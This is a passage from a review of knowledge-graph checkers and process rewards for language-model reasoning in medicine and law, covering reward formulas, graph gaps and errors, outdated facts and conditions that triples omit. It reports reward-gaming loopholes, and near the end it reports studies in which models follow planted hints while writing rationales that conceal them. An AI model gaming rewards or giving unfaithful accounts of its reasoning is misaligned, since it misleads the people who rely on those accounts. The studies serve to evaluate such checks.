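All three models became good at choosing the valid path out of ten. Qwen 2.5 became much worse at diagnosis and Gemma stayed the same. Qwen 3 improved, but its starting score was so low that it may have been failing to follow the format, and direct training helped it far more. Results were somewhat better on diagnostic exam questions from MedQA, where the best path-trained version of each model beat the untrained one by 1.2, 12.8 and 12.3 points. Training Gemma directly on MedQA still worked better than training it on paths.

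The models may have learned more about the task's format than about medicine. After imitation training on choosing one path out of ten, Qwen 2.5's score on that task rose from 19.34 to 52.93, but its score for choosing between two paths fell from 78.78 to 33.98. Learning what makes a path valid should have improved both scores.

#### Labels that depend only on the last node

Khatwani and colleagues labeled a path "valid" based only on where it ended, which limits what their result can show. One of their valid paths runs from "Elevated k", meaning high potassium, through a group of terms for chronic kidney disease to "K excess", which also means high potassium. The path doesn't explain why the patient's potassium is high. A medically sound path would count as invalid if it led to a complication that nobody had recorded.

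A model could therefore do well by reading only the last node of each path and predicting whether the patient has that condition, which makes the task close to a multiple-choice diagnosis question. High scores on it don't show that a model can recognize sound reasoning. Because nobody labeled the steps, the weak transfer also leaves open whether training on properly labeled steps would work.

Differences in wording also caused problems. When a model had to supply the last node of the potassium path, it wrote "Hyperkalemia", the medical term for high potassium, and the scoring counted it as a mismatch.

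Kansal and Jha attribute the weak transfer to the lack of a curriculum that builds from single facts to longer chains. That may be part of the reason, but the two studies also used very different tests. Khatwani and colleagues used hospital notes and exam questions from outside the graph, while Kansal and Jha used questions made from it. Khatwani and colleagues also tested the judge on making diagnoses itself, although reward models are normally used to reward or guide another model.

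*Reward on Path* (2026) reports better transfer for that second use. Its reward model also learns from correct answers alone, with no labels for the steps. Using its scores to guide the training of two existing retrieval systems raised their F1 on WebQSP and CWQ by 1.3 to 5.4 points. This is a much smaller change of task than going from judging paths to diagnosing patients, because the systems were still looking for answers to the same general-knowledge questions.

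### Rewarding relations, connections and claims

Two medical systems reward more than the presence of the right words. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, compare a small graph extracted from the model's rationale with a reference graph for the same case. The reward averages three scores, with a weight for each:

- **Nodes:** for each entity in the reference graph, the similarity of the closest entity in the rationale, averaged over all of them.
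- **Structure:** the share of reference triples that also appear in the rationale.
- **Chain:** the share of reference triples that appear in the rationale and belong to its largest connected piece.

Suppose the reference is a chain of four triples: fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, CYP2C9 metabolizes warfarin, warfarin reduces clotting, and clotting limits bleeding. A rationale that states all but the third gets 3/4 for structure. The missing triple splits the chain into pieces of two triples and one, so the chain score is 2/4. Kansal and Jha's formula would give this rationale full marks for the path because it names every entity.

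The structure score requires the relation to match as well as the entities, so it should penalize a rationale that has "speeds up" where the reference has "inhibits". But the match depends on embeddings and a similarity threshold, so opposites can still match, as they did in earlier checkers. All three scores measure only how much of the reference the rationale includes, so a model can add any number of false statements without losing points.

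Mu and colleagues built the reference graph from model output rather than a curated source like UMLS. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rationale for each case, and they accepted it if the answer was right. Three other models then extracted triples from the rationale, and the researchers kept those that at least two of the models agreed on. Agreement shows only that a triple reflects what Gemini wrote, so a false step behind a right answer can end up in the graph. Mu and colleagues warn that a flawed graph could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

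Mu and colleagues' results are still more encouraging for process rewards than Kansal and Jha's. The average of Llama 3.1 8B's published scores on six medical tests rose from 47.2% to 57.6% after fine-tuning and to 60.7% after reinforcement learning. They report that reinforcement learning with only an answer reward gave marginal gains over the fine-tuned model. Removing only the chain score lowered performance by one to two points.

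Three language models also graded the reasoning behind correct answers. AlphaMed, a model trained by rewarding answers alone, matched MedCEG's 75.41% on MedQA but scored as low as 0.98 for logical coherence. MedCEG averaged 8.64 over five criteria, and the next best model averaged 7.89. Human experts scored 500 of the rationales, and 73.6% of the automatic scores were within half a point of theirs. These results are good evidence that a model can match another's accuracy while writing much worse explanations, but weaker evidence that the graph reward caused the difference, because the models also had different training data.

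#### Scoring what the model claims

Lung-R1 starts from the model's own statements. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph of lung medicine with about 59,000 nodes and 164,000 links, which clinicians helped to check. Half of the reward is for the diagnosis, scored from 0 to 5 and divided by 5. A quarter is for claims that the graph supports:

claim support = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

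The last quarter measures the share of the rationale's relations that have a valid type and the right direction. For example, "pneumonia causes fever" would pass, but "fever causes pneumonia" would fail.

Dividing by the number of claims the model makes means that every unsupported claim lowers the score, which was not true of the coverage formulas. But a model can now protect its score by making only a few safe claims, and the score also penalizes true claims that are missing from the graph.

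The weights also allow some strange results. A completely wrong diagnosis with perfectly supported reasoning scores 0.5, the same as a perfect diagnosis with no supported reasoning. A diagnosis rated 2 out of 5 with perfectly supported reasoning scores higher than both, at 0.7.

The graph reward improved the results only slightly. On 300 patient records, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 4.3575 out of 5 for diagnosis before reinforcement learning and 4.3583 after it. Its score on open questions about lung medicine rose from 4.298 to 4.416, and it answered one more of the 250 multiple-choice questions correctly. Nearly all of the improvement in diagnosis, from 3.77 to 4.36, came from the earlier fine-tuning on worked examples, which were also written using the graph. Zeng and colleagues don't compare the graph reward with a reward for the diagnosis alone, so even the gain on open questions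 may not be due to the graph.

### When later steps hide an earlier mistake

A process reward has to combine the scores of several steps into one number. If it averages them, a few good steps can make up for a bad one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, call this "risk compensation" and argue that it is unacceptable in medicine and law, where one false step can invalidate the whole argument. Their system, the Schema-aware Cumulative Process Reward Model, multiplies the scores instead. Here are two made-up paths with three steps each, where a higher score means that a step is more likely to be sound:

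| Path | Step scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad step | 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Three mediocre steps | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Averaging the step scores slightly favors the path with the bad step, while multiplying them strongly favors the other path because later steps can't raise the product.

Multiplication has its own bias, against long paths. Five steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.77, while two such steps have a product of 0.90, although no single step is worse. SCPRM therefore adds a second term:

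reward = log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₖ) + log w

Here p is the estimated risk that a step is wrong, so 1 − p is the step's score, and adding the logarithms of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the scores. The last term, w, estimates how well the path so far fits the kind of answer the question needs. For example, answering a question might require a path from a disease to a gene to a microRNA, a small molecule that regulates genes. A path that completes this sequence gets a higher w than one that stopped early, which partly offsets the penalty for its extra length.

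The training labels also avoid the main weakness in Khatwani and colleagues' study. A path that reaches the right answer through a wrong step counts as a bad example, and the model learns to give it a low score from the first wrong step onward.

SCPRM guides a search through the graph by scoring each path as it grows, rather than training the model that answers the question. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it picked the better of two paths 95.3% of the time on medical questions and 88.1% of the time on questions about Chinese criminal law, compared with 91.8% and 86.7% for an ordinary process reward model. Legal results are rare in this field, which mostly studies medicine.

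The effect on final answers was smaller. With SCPRM guiding the search, a correct answer was among the top three for 85.0% of medical questions and 82.3% of legal ones. The best rival system scored about 2 points lower on the medical questions and about 1 point lower on the legal ones. SCPRM's own scores varied by about 2 points from run to run, so its lead may be due to chance, especially on the legal questions. Chen and colleagues also made these questions from the same graphs that SCPRM searched.

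Multiplying also makes false alarms permanent. If the model wrongly gives a sound step a score of 0.10, the search will probably abandon that path, however good the rest of it is. Chen and colleagues tested SCPRM with up to half of its training schemas corrupted, and its accuracy declined only gradually. But the schemas affect the w term, so that test doesn't measure how wrong labels on the steps would affect accuracy.

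## Gaps and errors in the graph

A checker can reject a sound step because its graph lacks the relevant fact, or pass a false step because its graph contains the same mistake. How often these errors happen depends on how complete and accurate the graph is, and on what the checker does when a lookup finds nothing.

### What a missing fact means

The opposite of the open-world assumption is the *closed-world assumption*, which treats every absent fact as false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world program answers "no" and an open-world program answers "unknown". Here "no" is correct, but the closed-world program would also wrongly deny that Curie was a French citizen,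 because the graph lacks that fact too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a graph holds 70% of the true facts that rationales use, and that each gap is independent of the others. The chance that it holds all three facts in a true three-fact rationale is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. For five facts, the chance is about 17%. To fully cover 90% of true three-fact rationales, the graph would need about 97% of the facts.

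Now suppose a model writes 3,000 factual steps, of which 150 are false, and everything in the graph is correct. The checker gives these verdicts:

| Steps | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,995 true steps that the graph contains | Pass | Pass |
| 855 true steps that the graph lacks | Wrong | Unknown |
| 150 false steps | Wrong | Unknown |

Both rules accept the same steps and differ only in how they label the rest, which make up a third of the steps and include all the errors. The closed-world checker rejects these steps, so it catches every error, but about six in seven of its rejections are false alarms. The open-world checker leaves them unjudged, so it raises no false alarms but also catches no errors.

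The 34% figure also depends on the gaps being independent. The graph would fully cover 70% of rationales if the same ones contained all the gaps, but only 10% if the gaps were spread as widely as possible. Some clustering is likely, because a graph that lacks one fact about a new drug probably lacks others. Coverage would then be above 34% on average but very poor for new drugs and rare diseases.

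A compromise is the *partial completeness assumption*. If the graph lists at least one value for a relation, the program treats the list as complete. If it lists none, the program treats the answer as unknown. This works well for birthplaces. It fails for Curie's citizenship because the graph lists only Poland, so the program still rejects France. It also fails when a drug inhibits several enzymes and the graph lists only one.

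A builder can try to work out which relations allow only one value. Qudus, Röder and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Checking over Knowledge Graphs*, give a "functionality score", the number of entities that have a relation divided by the number of triples with that relation. Birth dates score 1. If 100 drugs had 250 "inhibits" links between them, that relation would score 0.4, so the checker shouldn't treat a claim as false just because the graph doesn't list the enzyme. But gaps can distort the score. If the graph happened to list only one enzyme per drug, "inhibits" would score 1. Having an expert certify particular lists as complete is safer, but it takes time, and someone has to recertify the lists when the facts change.

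### How complete real graphs are

Razniewski and colleagues define a graph's *recall* as the share of true facts of a given kind that it contains. If Curie won 37 awards and the graph lists two, its recall for her awards is 5.4%. Usually nobody knows the true total, so researchers have to estimate it or look for facts that must exist.

Everyone has a birthplace, so a graph that lists none for a person is missing a fact. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million people in a copy of Wikidata from August 2026. About 64% had no birthplace listed and 62% had no citizenship listed. In 2016, Wikidata named the father of only 2% of the people in it, according to *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018).

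These counts record only whether the graph has any value for a property, so a person with three citizenships counts as covered even if the graph lists just one. Kronk also tested whether the gaps were completely random and rejected this for every property tested, including citizenship, birthplace and occupation. This is further reason to doubt the independence assumed in the 34% calculation.

When the total is unknown, the pattern of edits can provide an estimate. Razniewski and colleagues describe a formula for graphs that many people edit:

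estimated total = entities in the graph / (1 − f/n)

Edit histories can help estimate how many entities a graph is missing. If most of the entities edited during some period were edited only once, editors are probably still finding new ones. The estimated total is the number of entities in the graph divided by the share of edited entities that were edited more than once. Suppose a graph has 900 drugs, and in one month editors worked on 200 of them, 20 only once. The share is 180 / 200, or 0.9, so the estimated total is 900 / 0.9, or 1,000, and about 100 drugs are missing. In tests on Wikidata, such estimates approached the true total for five of eight classes. The method depends on many people adding facts independently, so it doesn't suit a merged research graph like PrimeKG.

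Finding gaps in medical vocabularies usually requires experts. In *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*, experts reviewed two samples of 96 concepts from SNOMED CT's branch for eye and vision findings. They found missing relationships for 44% of the concepts in the sample from an area where the researchers expected more gaps, and for 25% in the other sample.

*Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* explains that a search for patients with a broad type of disease will miss those whose specific diagnosis lacks an "is a" link to that type. A missing link could also prevent a checker from confirming a correct reasoning step. If the graph didn't record that amoxicillin is a penicillin, a program couldn't use a rule about penicillin allergy to confirm that an allergic patient should avoid amoxicillin.

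None of these figures gives the 70% in the worked example, because they cover particular kinds of fact rather than the facts that rationales use. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* suggests measuring completeness against the queries people make. A hospital could do this by taking true steps from its own model's rationales and counting how many the graph contains.

### How accurate they are

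Researchers usually estimate a graph's accuracy by having experts judge a random sample of its triples. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) explains that the share judged correct estimates the accuracy of the whole graph, with a margin of error. If 86 of 100 sampled triples are correct, for instance, the graph's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 91%.

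Researchers often repeat that DBpedia is about 80% correct, but according to slides for *HybridFC*, that figure is for version 3.6, an early release. FactCheck's sample from a later release was similar, at 85% correct. Wikidata's errors seem to be more common for obscure entities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited 557 questions drawn from Wikidata and found that Wikidata credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it and still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in a city Roku had left in 2019.

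Experts have also found errors in SNOMED CT. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* reports that in SNOMED CT's branch for medical procedures, 15.4% of concepts in small groups of similar concepts had errors, compared with 8.8% in large groups. These percentages count concepts with at least one error, so the share of wrong triples is probably lower.

Auditors of UMLS often look for contradictions instead of sampling. *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources* gives the example of globular actin, which UMLS classed as both a protein and part of a cell. This method can find conflicting categories, but it would miss a link from a drug to the wrong enzyme, because the categories would still be valid.

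#### Graphs extracted from papers

Programs that extract triples from papers make many more mistakes. SemMedDB, a widely used medical graph, held about 129 million triples from 37 million publications in February 2024. Its extractor, SemRep, relies on hand-written language rules and UMLS. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach* (Ming, Zhang and Kilicoglu, 2024) reports several tests of SemRep and of a trained classifier meant to find relations that SemRep misses. The result for substance interactions comes from *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*. In the table, precision is the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall is the share of relations in the text that the program finds.

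| Program and test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SemRep, 500 sentences from abstracts | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| SemRep, the same sentences with stricter marking | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| SemRep, 200 sentences on substance interactions | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SemRep, links between chemicals and diseases | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Trained classifier, part of the 500 sentences | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The warfarin example concerns substance interactions, where about two in five of SemRep's triples were wrong. Ming and colleagues estimate that their classifier could double the size of SemMedDB. But only 67% of the 506 additional triples they checked by hand were correct, so a checker that used the larger database would cover more claims but also rely on many more false facts.

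Other studies report higher accuracy. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* reports that 86% of its results from SemMedDB were correct, but it examined only the results of its own queries. Anyone building a checker therefore needs an accuracy figure for the kind of fact it will look up.

All the figures in the table measure whether the program read a sentence correctly. Even a program that made no reading mistakes would copy a paper's errors into the graph.

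Under the exact-triple rule, a false triple lets a false step pass only if the model makes the same mistake. If the graph wrongly contained the triple "fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6", for example, only a step making that same claim would pass because of it. Such matches should be rare when the graph's errors and the model's are unrelated, but they become likely when both were built from the same papers. For relations with only one value, a false triple can also cause false alarms. If the graph still listed Roku's old headquarters, a step that correctly gave the new one would be flagged.

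### Facts that expire

A graph can also become outdated. Merck withdrew the arthritis drug rofecoxib in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The triple (rofecoxib, treats, arthritis) is still true, since the drug did relieve symptoms, but using it to approve a prescription would be a serious mistake. The graph needs a separate, dated fact about whether doctors can prescribe the drug.

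Medical guidelines also change. A recommendation to start daily aspirin might match one year's guideline and contradict the next year's, although aspirin itself hasn't changed. In law, a checker sometimes needs the older version, because a criminal court generally applies the law in force at the time of the conduct. A checker that had only the amended statute could reject a correct argument about an earlier act.

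If the graph stores a start and end date for each fact, the program can easily check whether the date that matters to the question, such as the day of the prescription or the alleged crime, falls between them. These dates are often missing, so researchers have tried to predict them.

TemporalFC turns the subject, relation and object of a triple into embeddings, from which a neural network predicts the year in which the triple is most plausible. A checker could compare that year with the one in the rationale. But a single year can't represent a fact that holds for several years, such as Barack Obama's presidency from 2009 to 2017.

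In *RANGEFC*, Qamar, Qudus and colleagues built a successor to TemporalFC that predicts both ends of the period together. For comparison, they ran TemporalFC twice, once for each end. They scored both systems by overlap, the number of years in both the predicted and true periods divided by the number in either. Obama's presidency ran from 2009 to 2017, so a prediction of 2010 to 2016 would score 7/9, or 0.78.

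On 13,405 facts from Wikidata, RANGEFC had an average overlap of 0.661, compared with 0.624 for TemporalFC. TemporalFC had a smaller average error on start dates (12 years against 19), while RANGEFC had a smaller one on end dates (21 years against 29). Both scored only about 0.41 on political offices, the type of fact in the test most like a law's period in force.

Errors this large make both systems unsuitable for deciding whether a drug was on the market last year. Qamar and colleagues also left out facts without an end date, including everything still in force, which a checker for doctors would use most. For medicine and law, it makes more sense to get dates from regulators and official journals than to predict them.

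#### When later research overturns a claim

*MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical graph of about 3 million distinct triples. A language model extracted them from 10 million abstracts, which it processed in order of publication from 1975 to 2023. Each triple has a confidence score, the identifiers of the abstracts that support it, and the date of the latest one. That date shows when a paper last repeated the claim, so a paper on the history of drug withdrawals could make an old claim about rofecoxib look recent.

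Repetition also raises the confidence score. If one abstract supports a triple with confidence 0.7 and another with 0.9, the combined score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.1), or 0.97. Like COPAAL's formula, this calculation treats the evidence as independent, although papers often repeat each other's claims. Three abstracts that each support a triple with confidence 0.6 would give it a score of 0.94, even if two of them only repeated the third.

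Negative findings have less influence because none of the graph's 12 relation types, which include "treat", "cause" and "inhibit", means "has no effect on". If a large trial finds that a drug doesn't work, the program has no direct way to record the result, and the older claim that it works can keep its high score. The graph also keeps only one relation for each pair of entities, so it can't record heart failure as both an indication and a contraindication for carvedilol.

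### Filling the gaps

One remedy is to predict the missing links. A link-prediction model gives each entity and relation a list of numbers and adjusts them until stored triples score higher than made-up ones. Once trained, it can score triples that the graph lacks with little computation. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe VISE, a system that improves the predictions by adding logical rules and constraints.

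A link-prediction model favors links that are typical of similar entities, much as a language model does when it guesses. The antifungal terbinafine inhibits CYP2D6, for example, so the model could easily and wrongly predict the same of fluconazole, another antifungal. The checker would then confirm a false step that it was supposed to catch. Predicted links are better used to suggest what an editor should look up next.

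#### Adding facts from text: SHALLKNOW

A builder can instead extract missing facts from documents. SHALLKNOW, the system with which Qudus and colleagues raised COPAAL's scores, does this in five steps:

1. It finds the Wikipedia articles about the entities in the claims, and the articles those link to.
2. A language model rewrites each article as a short, plain paragraph.
3. A program replaces pronouns with names.
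4. Two extraction tools turn the paragraph into triples that use Wikidata's existing relations.
5. If they find too few, the language model extracts more and may invent new relations.

In one example, Wikidata had entries for Edith, Otto and Anne Frank but lacked the links between them. SHALLKNOW added that Edith was Otto's wife and Anne's mother.

Qudus and colleagues tested ten path-based methods on three sets of claims. The table gives the AUC for three of these methods before and after adding the new facts. PredPath learns which paths distinguish true claims from false ones, and FAVEL combines the scores of several methods.

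| Method | BPDP | FactBench | FAVEL-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPAAL | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.75 |
| PredPath | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| FAVEL | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.79 |

COPAAL's gain of 0.24 was the largest in the study, and most gains were below 0.1. Qudus and colleagues suggest that the gains on BPDP were small because the graph already connected BPDP's entities well. That doesn't explain why COPAAL was barely better than chance on BPDP both before and after.

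Two experts judged samples of 100 from two groups of new facts and found 86% correct among those with existing relations and 89% among those with new ones. If those rates hold for all of the roughly 133,000 facts left after filtering, about 18,000 are false. A method that weighs many paths can tolerate some false facts, but a single one can cause an error in a checker that passes a step on one matching triple.

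The extraction took about 85 hours for 3,238 entities, or about a minute and a half each. At that rate, covering PrimeKG's 129,000 nodes would take the same server about 140 days. The method also needs a text that contains the missing fact, and there may be few such texts for new drugs.

#### Keeping sources and going back to them

A checker can make better use of uncertain facts if the graph records where each came from. When a journal retracts a paper, an editor can find every triple that depends on it. Recorded sources also show whether several databases confirm a fact independently or all copied it from one study. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe a graph for precision medicine that labels its relations with levels of evidence, so a checker could accept a drug interaction supported by a clinical trial but flag one supported only by a single case report. Someone has to assign those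 levels and keep them current, and merging databases often loses the original source.

When the graph lacks the facts to check a step, the checker can fall back on documents such as drug labels, guidelines or statutes. These are often more current than the graph, but searching them takes time, and a language model usually judges whether they support the step. The checker should show readers whether a step passed on that judgment or because it matched a stored triple.

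### When a language model builds the graph

MedKGent's graph has another weakness as a standard for judging language models: a language model built it. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, extracted the triples and settled conflicts between them. It might have read that a drug "was associated with" lower blood pressure and recorded that the drug treats high blood pressure. Another model, trained on much of the same literature, might make the same unsupported inference in a rationale. The checker would then find a matching triple and pass the step, and the match would be mistaken for independent confirmation.

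MedKGent sets a triple's initial confidence score by running the same model on an abstract several times and taking the share of runs that produce the triple. A mistake that the model makes every time therefore gets a perfect initial score.

Zhang and colleagues checked the triples with two other language models and two human experts. GPT-4.1 rated 85% of a large sample as valid, and DeepSeek-V3 rated 88%. Both experts rated more than 86% of a smaller sample as valid. "Valid" included triples that were only "likely correct", and the models and experts judged the triples against the abstracts, so the figures don't measure whether the triples are medically correct.

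The human ratings are the most useful part of this evidence because they don't depend on a language model's judgment. Zhang and colleagues also report that the two models scored about 95% on precision, recall and F1 against the experts' ratings. That F1 is only slightly above the roughly 92% that a judge would get by approving every triple, if 86% of them are valid. The tests also don't measure how often a model writing rationales would repeat the false triples, which is the figure that matters most for a checker.

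SAFE's extracted graphs carry a similar risk, although Kwon and colleagues used them only to prepare training data. Using different models to build the graph and write the rationales helps only if the models make different mistakes, and the models in FactCheck often made the same ones. A hospital could still use an extracted graph to find evidence quickly, since each triple in MedKGent's graph can be traced to its source abstracts. The verdict would then come from a graph that people maintain, or from a pharmacist who reads the abstract.

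## What a passed check does not show

A doctor who followed a rationale could harm the patient even if the graph had no gaps or errors and a checker had matched every step to the right triple.

### Conditions that a triple leaves out

Take an eight-year-old with influenza and a high fever. A model recommends aspirin, and its rationale matches two triples:

- (influenza, causes, fever)
- (aspirin, treats, fever)

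Suppose a model recommends aspirin for a child with influenza because influenza causes fever and aspirin reduces fever. Both steps match true triples in the knowledge graph, so the checker passes the argument. But doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with influenza because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver. The same argument would be acceptable for many adults, and the checker passes it in both cases because the triples don't include the patient's age.

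A complete graph would also contain the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. But a checker that looks up only the steps in the rationale would miss this link, because it isn't in the rationale. To catch it, the checker would have to search separately for reasons not to give each recommended drug and compare the results with the patient's record.

Many conditions are matters of degree. A drug given at a dose that is safe for healthy kidneys can build up to a dangerous level when the kidneys are failing, and the cut-off may be a blood test value. Plain triples also leave out probability. The triple (drug, may cause, liver failure) is the same whether the drug harms one patient in a hundred or one in a million.

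In law, the missing condition is often an exception. Suppose a 16-year-old signs an agreement to buy a motorbike, and a model concludes that she has to pay because the agreement is a contract and contracts bind the people who sign them. Each step could match a triple in the knowledge graph, but under the traditional common-law rule, a minor can usually cancel a contract. That exception has its own exception for necessities, such as food, and the seller might argue that she needs the motorbike to get to work.

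#### What qualifiers can repair

A graph can store some of these conditions as qualifiers, the extra details that TriQua attaches to a triple. *Understanding the Embedding Models on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graph* (2025) writes such a fact as F(s, r, o, Q), where s, r and o are the head, relation and tail of the main triple and Q is a set of qualifier-value pairs. For example, (aspirin, treats, fever) could carry the qualifier {patient: adult}.

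Qualifiers also keep related details together. *RAHC* (2026), which deals with making new materials, describes two procedures for the same material, each with its own solvent and temperature. Because each procedure has its own qualifiers, a program won't combine the solvent from one with the temperature from the other. Drug doses need qualifiers too, because if a graph stored two doses and two groups of patients as four separate triples, a program couldn't tell which dose was for patients with failing kidneys.

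*A Survey of Link Prediction in N-ary Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that qualifiers don't suit facts with no natural head and tail. For example, taking an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug), a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller together can cause sudden kidney injury. The warning concerns the combination, so a graph needs one fact with all three drugs as participants. *HyperRAG* (2026) argues that any straightforward way of splitting such a fact into pairs loses information about which participants belonged together, what role each one played, or how often they occurred together.

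Many relations in existing graphs involve more than two participants. *Two-dimensional Taxonomy for N-ary Knowledge Representation Learning Methods* (2025) cites a finding that 61% of the relations in Freebase do. Researchers built some standard test graphs by converting these facts into triples, and the conversion may have permanently lost information.

Facts with qualifiers take more work, because someone has to enter the conditions and the checker has to find the matching details in the patient's record. A fact without qualifiers is also ambiguous, because it may hold for everyone or its conditions may be missing. Treating it as unconditional brings back the aspirin problem, but requiring every condition to match will increase false alarms. To handle exceptions to exceptions, as in the motorbike case, the builder needs logical rules because a list of qualifiers isn't enough.

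### True steps that don't support the conclusion

Two true facts can share an entity without proving anything about the entities at either end. Whether they do depends on the relations:

| True facts | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is a penicillin. Penicillins are antibiotics. | Amoxicillin is an antibiotic. | Yes |
| Influenza is associated with fever. Fever is associated with malaria. | Influenza is associated with malaria. | No |
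| The combined contraceptive pill prevents pregnancy. Pregnancy can cause blood clots. | The pill prevents blood clots. | Not in general |

"Is a" relations can be chained. If every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. The same inference isn't valid for "associated with", since two unrelated illnesses can both be associated with fever. It can fail even when both associations are strong. If the correlation is 0.7 both between A and B and between B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.02 to 1.

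The pill example fails for a different reason. The pill lowers the risk of clots by preventing pregnancy, but it also contains estrogen, which raises that risk directly. The overall effect depends partly on whether the woman would otherwise have become pregnant. A path shows only one route from cause to effect, so it can't show which of the two effects is larger.

A builder can reduce these errors by listing which relations may be combined and what conclusion each pair allows. Without such a list, a path may be little more than a series of loosely related facts. Kansal and Jha, who reward models for using the words on a path, give the example of a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The question is what matters most when choosing a drug to help her regain muscle. The correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need contraception.

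The path printed with this example passes through brain tumors and hydroxycarbamide, another cancer drug, before it reaches the steroid oxandrolone. Its links have labels such as "may treat" and "may contraindicate", but the danger of hydroxycarbamide in pregnancy is not evidence about oxandrolone. The model's rationale sensibly omits these intermediate steps and directly cites the risk of birth defects. It also contains the false claim that the patient, who is 17, is "not yet of childbearing age", which undermines the argument about birth defects.

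#### An official answer with an unsupported cause

Another of Kansal and Jha's sample questions concerns a 58-year-old man with flushing, diarrhea and wheezing. A tumor in his small intestine has spread to his liver, and tests suggest carcinoid syndrome, in which a tumor releases hormones into the blood. He also has swelling, fluid in his abdomen, and low levels of antibodies and of albumin, a major blood protein. He has normal levels of C3 and C4, two proteins in the complement system, which is part of the immune system.

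The question is what is most likely contributing to the patient's low antibody levels. The official answer is that he is losing antibodies through his gut because of a protein-losing enteropathy "secondary to chronic diarrhea and complement hyperactivation".

Protein loss through the gut is a plausible explanation. *Clinical characteristics and risk factors of protein-losing enteropathy* reports that the condition typically lowers albumin and antibodies together, and that cancer is one of its known causes. No other option includes this kind of protein loss, so this may well be the best of the four. However, the paper lists diarrhea as a symptom of the condition, not a cause.

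Complement hyperactivation can cause protein-losing enteropathy in a disorder called CHAPLE. *C5 inhibition restores B cell homeostasis and humoral immunity in CHAPLE disease* describes it as an ultra-rare inherited disease caused by mutations in both copies of the *CD55* gene. *Pozelimab for CHAPLE disease* cites estimates of fewer than 100 patients worldwide. Nothing in the question suggests that this man has CHAPLE.

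His normal C3 and C4 don't support the official answer of complement hyperactivation, but they don't rule it out either. In *CHAPLE‐Like Enteropathy and Renal Microangiopathy in an Adult Patient With CD46 Deficiency*, Erden, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a 23-year-old woman with a similar illness and normal levels of both, who improved on a drug that blocks complement. They explain that the protein CD46 controls complement on the surface of cells, so normal levels in the blood don't exclude a fault.

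A doctor would also want to examine his heart. *Update on Pathophysiology, Treatment, and Complications of Carcinoid Syndrome* estimates that about 20% of patients with the syndrome have carcinoid heart disease, which can lead to heart failure with swelling and fluid in the abdomen. Cardiovascular disease is another known cause of protein-losing enteropathy. The question doesn't mention a heart scan, so heart disease is only a possibility.

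A graph could correctly contain the triple (complement hyperactivation, causes, protein-losing enteropathy), because this happens in CHAPLE disease. But a patient with protein-losing enteropathy doesn't necessarily have complement hyperactivation. A checker that accepted the triple as evidence that they do would pass an explanation that the patient's record doesn't support.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

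A model that already has an answer, like the one that had memorized the warfarin answer, can write suitable steps for it. Mentioning the right entities and relations therefore doesn't show that the model used those steps to reach its answer, though Kansal and Jha claim on their project page that such a model has "demonstrably engaged with the right axiomatic steps".

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether a model's stated reasoning influenced its answer. It cut rationales short after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the answer stayed the same from some point on, the later steps had probably not influenced it.

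#### Experiments with planted hints

Many recent experiments add a hint to the question and check whether the model's rationale mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write a long passage of "thinking" before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, a faithful rationale should have mentioned the hint.

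Five of the hints were written statements, and they led to 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also varied with the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
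| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The professor hint is probably closest to hospital practice, where a note may include a senior doctor's opinion. A model could adopt that opinion and then justify it using only true statements about pharmacology.

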